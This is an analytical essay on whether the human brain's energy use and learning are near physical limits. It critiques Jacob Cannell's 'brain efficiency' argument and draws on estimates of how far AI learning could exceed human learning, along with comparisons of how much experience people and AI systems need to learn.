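1. Where researchers can calculate a physical limit, evolution has usually come close to it.
2. Learning resembles the traits they have checked.
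3. The brain's learning is therefore probably close to its limit, and AI has little room to surpass it.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has made the best-known defence of a near-optimal brain. His case is more careful than this outline because it consists mostly of estimates for the brain itself.

### Cannell's estimates

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) assesses five kinds of efficiency separately. He leaves out "software", meaning the quality of the skills and ways of thinking that a brain acquires.

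| Kind of efficiency | Cannell's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Energy | Within about a factor of ten of the limit for a brain of its size |
| Size | 10 to 100 times larger than necessary, partly because a smaller brain would overheat |
| Speed | A million times slower than computer chips, but sensibly slow for its energy budget |
| Circuits | Probably close to the fewest steps possible for tasks such as vision |
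| Learning from data | No evidence of inefficiency |

The energy estimate is the most detailed. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. (An electronvolt is the energy one electron gains from one volt.) Cannell argues that a reliable signal needs up to about 1 electronvolt. He treats a nerve fibre as a chain of segments one nanometre long, each of which uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to pass on a bit. With about 10¹⁸ nanometres (a million kilometres) of wiring carrying 10 bits per second, the brain would need at least

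10 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 10¹⁸ = 1 watt

for its wiring. Cannell estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, and puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts.

In later discussions he argued that, because evolution had come close to the limit in so many respects, efficiency should be the default assumption for the rest. He thinks evolution found near-optimal designs for general learning long before humans appeared, and that people owe their abilities to language and a larger version of the standard primate brain. If he is right, AI would match the brain only when computer chips were nearing their own limits, which would leave little room for a sudden leap beyond the brain.

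Cannell claims that the brain is near-optimal in how much its predictions improve per bit of experience and per unit of computation. He also says that a learner can always improve its sample efficiency by doing more computation. So even if he is right about the brain, an AI with plenty of computing power could learn from much less experience than a person needs.

### Is the brain near a thermodynamic limit?

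In a 2023 reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil objected that Cannell's limits come from engineering, not thermodynamics. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and moving information need not erase any. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell also assumed that synapses use analogue multiplication, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts at eight-bit precision. Under Landauer's limit, a digital multiplication could use less than 0.32 electronvolts.

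Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat. Computers that recover this energy may never be practical at room temperature.

However, Cannell's lower bound seems to be wrong even for ordinary wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that one participant in a 2023 contest about the calculation worked out the heat lost in a 100-metre coaxial cable. With one watt of input, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's bound was about 10. The example shows that the bound is not a law of physics, though it doesn't show that a brain could save as much energy, because such a cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic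 to Cannell's view, became much more sceptical.

A different way of counting puts the brain much further from the limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume about ten bit erasures per arithmetic operation, so Landauer's limit would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A brain that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts would perform 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about 600,000 times fewer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar factor of about half a million, which Cannell rejected.

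Any count of the brain's operations is a guess, because a synapse passing on a signal is not doing arithmetic as a chip does. The brain's energy use could be ten times its lower limit or more than half a million times, depending mainly on whether the constraints include analogue signals and wires that waste energy.

Physicists have also disagreed. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation came anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert argued that the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has highly optimised its energy efficiency. He infers strong selection from high energy use. Strong selection gives grounds to expect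 that the brain wastes little energy for an organ made of cells, but not that it approaches the thermodynamic minimum. Selection on the energy use of a fly's photoreceptors is presumably strong too, yet they use at least tens of millions of times the minimum energy per bit.

This dispute matters less for AI than its length suggests. A machine drawing 20 kilowatts would use a thousand times as much power as a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. Such a machine could still outperform a perfectly energy-efficient brain if it learned better.

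### From efficient tissue to efficient learning

Critics also pointed out that a rat's brain would probably look near-optimal by most of Cannell's measures. Its neurons are about as efficient as ours, yet rats cannot learn algebra. Cannell replied that the human brain is larger and that language lets people learn from the experience of others. This is a reasonable explanation, but it implies that a brain can use energy and space efficiently even when a much more capable learner is possible.

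His direct evidence about learning is a comparison between the brain and artificial networks. He estimates that AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, matched human champions after studying 4 million positions. That is about 40,000 games, as many as a professional might play in ten years. But the training he describes, 100,000 updates with 4,000 positions each, comes to 400 million positions. At his rate of 100 positions per game, AlphaZero needed about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional.

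The corrected figure makes the brain look better relative to AlphaZero, but it doesn't show how close either comes to the best possible learner. Cannell responds that evolution and engineering are very different kinds of search, so when both arrive at similar designs, those designs are probably good. The argument has some force, but artificial neural networks began as imitations of the brain, so the two searches were not independent. Both could also be stuck near the same local optimum. In the discussion below *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell calls his case for efficient software "softer and less quantitative" than his case for efficient hardware.

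### Which traits researchers check

The general argument depends on how often evolution reaches physical limits, and the known cases are a poor guide to this because researchers tend to calculate limits for traits that already look impressive. Suppose that 20 out of 100 traits are near their limits, and that researchers calculate the limits for 10 of these but for only 4 of the other 80. A reader of the literature would find 10 out of 14 traits near their limits and conclude that traits reach their limits 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

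Critics of Cannell raised the related objection that he had checked only the easy cases. Animals have been under pressure to save energy, shed heat and react quickly for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution can adjust these traits without complex new genetic machinery. Harder cases include language, which is recent, and any ability that depends on a complicated design.

The survey of several thousand enzymes by Bar-Even and colleagues comes closest to a fair sample, because it included enzymes whether or not they were remarkable. The typical enzyme was thousands of times slower than diffusion allows. The table compares the typical enzyme with nine other traits. The last four columns give rough judgements of whether each trait meets the four proposed conditions.

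| Trait and measure | Distance to the limit | Strong, direct selection | One dominant task | Limit set by noise | Gradual route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis: absorbed photons that separate charges | 1.01–1.02 | Likely | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Triosephosphate isomerase: speed with scarce substrate | Close to 1 | Likely | Yes | No | Likely |
| Bee's eye: blur | About 1.1 | Likely | Yes | No | Yes |
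| Fly's H1 neuron: smallest detectable movement | About 3 | Likely | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Human night vision: share of photons detected | About 10 | Likely | Yes | Partly | Likely |
| *E. coli*: information about shallow gradients | About 70 | Uncertain | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Bone: strength compared with the strongest chemical bonds | About 800 | Partly | No | No | No |
| DNA copying: errors in the least accurate species | 1,000 or more | Weak | Yes | Partly | Yes |
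| Typical enzyme: speed with scarce substrate | 1,000–10,000 | Often weak | Usually | No | Unknown |
| Fly's photoreceptor: energy per bit | Tens of millions or more | Likely | No | Partly | Unknown |

All five traits within a factor of ten of their limits probably combine strong selection with one dominant task, and none of the other five clearly does. Whether noise sets the limit is a much worse predictor of how close a trait comes to it. The three traits closest to their limits face limits not set by noise, and *E. coli* falls far short of a limit that is. The entries in the column on gradual routes are mostly guesses.

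This pattern fits the conditions, but it is weak evidence that they predict anything. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how far each trait is from its limit, and with ten traits and four loosely defined conditions, some pattern was bound to appear.

Predictions that researchers could have made without knowing how close traits are to their physical limits have a mixed record. Those based on strong selection do best. As expected, DNA copying is much more accurate than transcription, and enzymes in central metabolism are faster than those in secondary metabolism. But the difference between the two groups of enzymes is small compared with their remaining distance from the limit, and transcription errors do not vary with population size as the theory implies. In a proper test, one group of biologists would rate a random sample of traits on the four conditions, and another group would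 measure how far each trait is from its limit.

### Evolution against engineers

Comparing organisms with machines does not require calculating a limit. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made rough estimates of this kind when Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017, was still a leading AI processor.

| Machine | Compared with its biological counterpart |
|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | 1,000 times worse in energy use |
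| Artificial heart | 10–100 times worse in energy use |
| Solar panel | 10 times better in efficiency, 10,000 times slower to repay the energy used to make it |
| V100 chip | 10–100 times worse in operations per watt |
| Light detector | 1,000–10,000 times worse for the same power |
| Machines that move about | 100 times worse in energy use |

Christiano concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as organisms for the same performance, and that the gap is even larger for the energy needed to make them. Many of his inputs are guesses. For example, he divided a dialysis machine's average power of about 170 watts by half a watt for a kidney, which he inferred from the kidney's share of body weight.

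AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) examined flight more closely. It multiplied each flyer's mass by the distance it could travel per joule of energy. The wandering albatross scored 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, and the best of nine machines, a Boeing 747, scored 0.39 to 0.83. The albatross was therefore two to eight times as efficient. AI Impacts took the fairly narrow range of all the scores as some evidence that more determined efforts would not easily produce much better ones.

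In October 2022, AI Impacts added a tenth machine, the Airbus Zephyr S, a light solar-powered drone. It scored 112, about 50 times the albatross's score. On the study's other measure, distance per unit of energy regardless of weight, the monarch butterfly stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from at least 3,000-fold to about 200-fold.

The main result reversed because the original study had left out the best machine, the Zephyr, and not because of any new discovery about albatrosses or aerodynamics. The Zephyr had flown for almost 26 days without landing in 2018, two years before that study. A comparison between the brain and other learning systems could just as easily leave out the best possible system, especially if nobody has built it yet.

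Comparing animals with machines can show that evolution is far from a limit, but not that it is close. The best possible design is at least as good as the best machine, so if a machine does 50 times better than an animal at some task, the animal is at least a factor of 50 from the limit, provided that the limit ignores constraints that only animals face. If the animal does better than the machine, both may still be far from the limit. A Zephyr aircraft does not have to lay eggs or find food, so outperforming an albatross doesn't show that the albatross is poorly designed for a bird that must do both. But estimates of how far AI could surpass the brain should ignore constraints of this kind, because AI does not face them.

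An evolved advantage can also shrink quickly. By Christiano's figures, a brain performed about 300 times as many operations per joule as a V100 GPU, before he adjusted for differences in precision and design. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the best chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which reduces the brain's lead to about fivefold. Part of the chips' improvement comes from using less precise numbers. The brain's earlier lead did not show that it had reached a limit.

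### Does learning resemble the near-optimal traits?

General learning ability has little in common with the traits at the top of the table. It affects reproduction through many steps and serves many tasks that sometimes conflict. Noise limits what anyone can learn in a small laboratory task, but in open-ended learning the main difficulty is deciding which possibilities to consider. Neurons also can't run every learning rule that a computer can. Natural selection may be able to improve a learning rule gradually through small adjustments, but not through larger changes.

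Direct evidence also shows that ordinary animals can learn less well than is physically possible. Fruit flies evolved to learn faster within a few dozen generations, and mice learned better after receiving extra copies of a single gene. These gains came with drawbacks, which suggests that the original animals were close to a good compromise between learning and other needs, but such a compromise can leave learning below its physical limit.

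In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg present a method for telling when people could improve on such a compromise. They propose that anyone who hopes to enhance a human trait should first explain why evolution has not already done so, and they describe three kinds of good explanation.

The trade-offs that shaped the brain have changed. An infant's brain uses a large share of its energy, and the birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head. More brain growth would have been dangerous when food was scarce and nobody could perform a caesarean, but it might be manageable now. Similarly, our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, which may be why people find it hard to concentrate on abstract work. The change is far greater for AI, since a data centre can supply a learning system with millions of times as much power as a body can supply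 to a brain.

Another answer is that people want abilities that evolution did not favour. A talent for mathematics might be worth having even if it meant having fewer children. AI developers likewise want systems that write software or discover drugs, and a brain that is excellent at raising a family on the savannah could be far from the best design for either task.

The remaining answer is that evolution faced restrictions. Bostrom and Sandberg divide these into three:

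- Evolution may be unable to make something at all. Cells cannot build high-performance silicon chips.
- It may be stuck at a local peak. The human appendix can become fatally infected, but a slightly smaller one gets infected more often, so selection may be unable to remove it by small steps.
- It may not have had enough time, since even a useful variant can take thousands of generations to spread.

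All three could apply to the brain's learning rule, although nobody has shown that it is stuck at a local peak.

If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. This concern is weaker for AI, because a new learning rule in a computer cannot damage an organ or shorten childhood. The method identifies where improvement is plausible, but not how large it could be.

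### An estimate of the room above human learning

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that AI training could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning. By efficiency they mean how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of computation, and they assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They reached their estimate by multiplying seven separate gains.

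| Source of the gain | Estimated factor | Would it imply a flaw in the brain's learning rule? |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 | No |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10 | No |
| Better-quality data | 3–300 | No |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | Only compared with rules that neurons cannot run |
| Combining the best human gene variants and extending them | 3–10 | Possibly |
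| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 | Yes |
| Better communication between learners | 3–10 | No |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 90 trillion, or roughly 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

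Most of the estimate does not depend on how well evolution designed the learning rule. The three gains from better data account for 2 to 8.5 of the original 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, while gene variants and a better algorithm together account for only 1 to 2.5. If evolution had perfected the learning rule, those last two gains would disappear, but the others would still multiply to between about 800 and 300 billion before reducing for overlap. Cannell could therefore be right about the learning rule but still wrong that AI has little room to improve on the brain.

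The largest and most doubtful gain comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 DeepMind finding that a language model makes the best use of its computation when it trains on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in the network. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as one such number, and each of the roughly 10⁹ seconds in 30 years as one piece of data. By this standard, the brain has about two million times too little data for its size, and a smaller brain with much more experience could match it using about 30,000 times less computation.

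Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion by counting bits. He estimates that people take in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, mostly through their eyes, and that their synapses can store about as much, which would make the brain well matched to its experience. Neither method is obviously right, because nobody knows how much of what people see and hear is useful for learning, or whether a scaling law for language models applies to brains.

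This gain would not improve sample efficiency either, because it saves computation by using more experience. An animal with a short life needs to learn more from each experience, even if that takes a larger brain. A brain that seems to waste computation could therefore be a sensible adaptation for learning from limited experience.

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty and say that estimating it involves a fair amount of guesswork. They note that nobody has seen efficiency gains this large. The largest they cite is a hundredfold reduction, over three years, in the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model. But they think a better algorithm, or escaping the brain's physical constraints, could produce gains above their upper figures.

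One reader asked why a fundamentally better algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that this estimate was especially ungrounded. He had interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how large each would be, and he thought he had probably understated the uncertainty. An earlier note by Davidson and colleagues had given 4 to 12 orders of magnitude on similar grounds. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it identifies several advantages that AI could have even over a perfectly evolved learner.

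### How much experience people and AI need

The gap in sample efficiency is clearest in language learning. By early adolescence, a child has heard or read up to about 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 27 trillion English words, about 270,000 times as many as the child encounters. In a keynote summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli*, the Stanford scientist Surya Ganguli likewise said that modern AI needs orders of magnitude more language than people do. He attributed part of the problem to redundant training data, which developers could reduce by choosing texts that add new information.

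The child has an evolved brain and spends years seeing and handling the things that words refer to, while the model starts with random settings and receives mainly text. The model also learns many languages, programming and more subjects than anyone could study. The ratio therefore overstates how much text a model needs for a child's command of language. In a 2023 contest called BabyLM, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, and the best did better on some language tests than models trained on trillions. The BabyLM models compensated for having less text by going over it many times.

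In video games, people have the advantage in prior experience. EfficientZero, an AI system from 2021, started each Atari game knowing nothing and reached human-level scores after two hours of play per game, about as long as the human testers had practised. But it also rehearsed a huge number of imagined moves, as Cannell points out, so it matched how efficiently people learn from play by practising much more internally.

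A fairer comparison tests how well a person and a model learn something new when both have already learned a lot. In 2024 Google tested its Gemini 1.5 model on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The person already knew English and some linguistics, and the model had trained on a vast amount of text in other languages.

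| Task | Person's new experience | AI's new experience | Person's prior learning | AI's prior training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | Up to 100 million words | About 27 trillion words | Sight, touch and social life alongside the words | None |
| Go | About 40,000 games | About 4 million games | General education | None |
| Atari games | About 2 hours | 2 hours | A lifetime among objects | None |
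| Translating into Kalamang | Grammar book, word list, 400 sentences | The same | English, some linguistics | A vast amount of text |

Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains also use orders of magnitude less energy than AI for a lifetime of learning and adaptation. Energy use does not measure sample efficiency, since a learner could use little energy and still need a lot of experience.

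Much of the apparent difference in how much data people and AI need to learn depends on when the count starts. A model that needed trillions of words to learn its first languages can pick up another from one book. People also rely on earlier learning and on evolved abilities. No comparison so far has given a person and a machine the same prior knowledge, new experience and computation, so none can isolate the quality of their learning rules.
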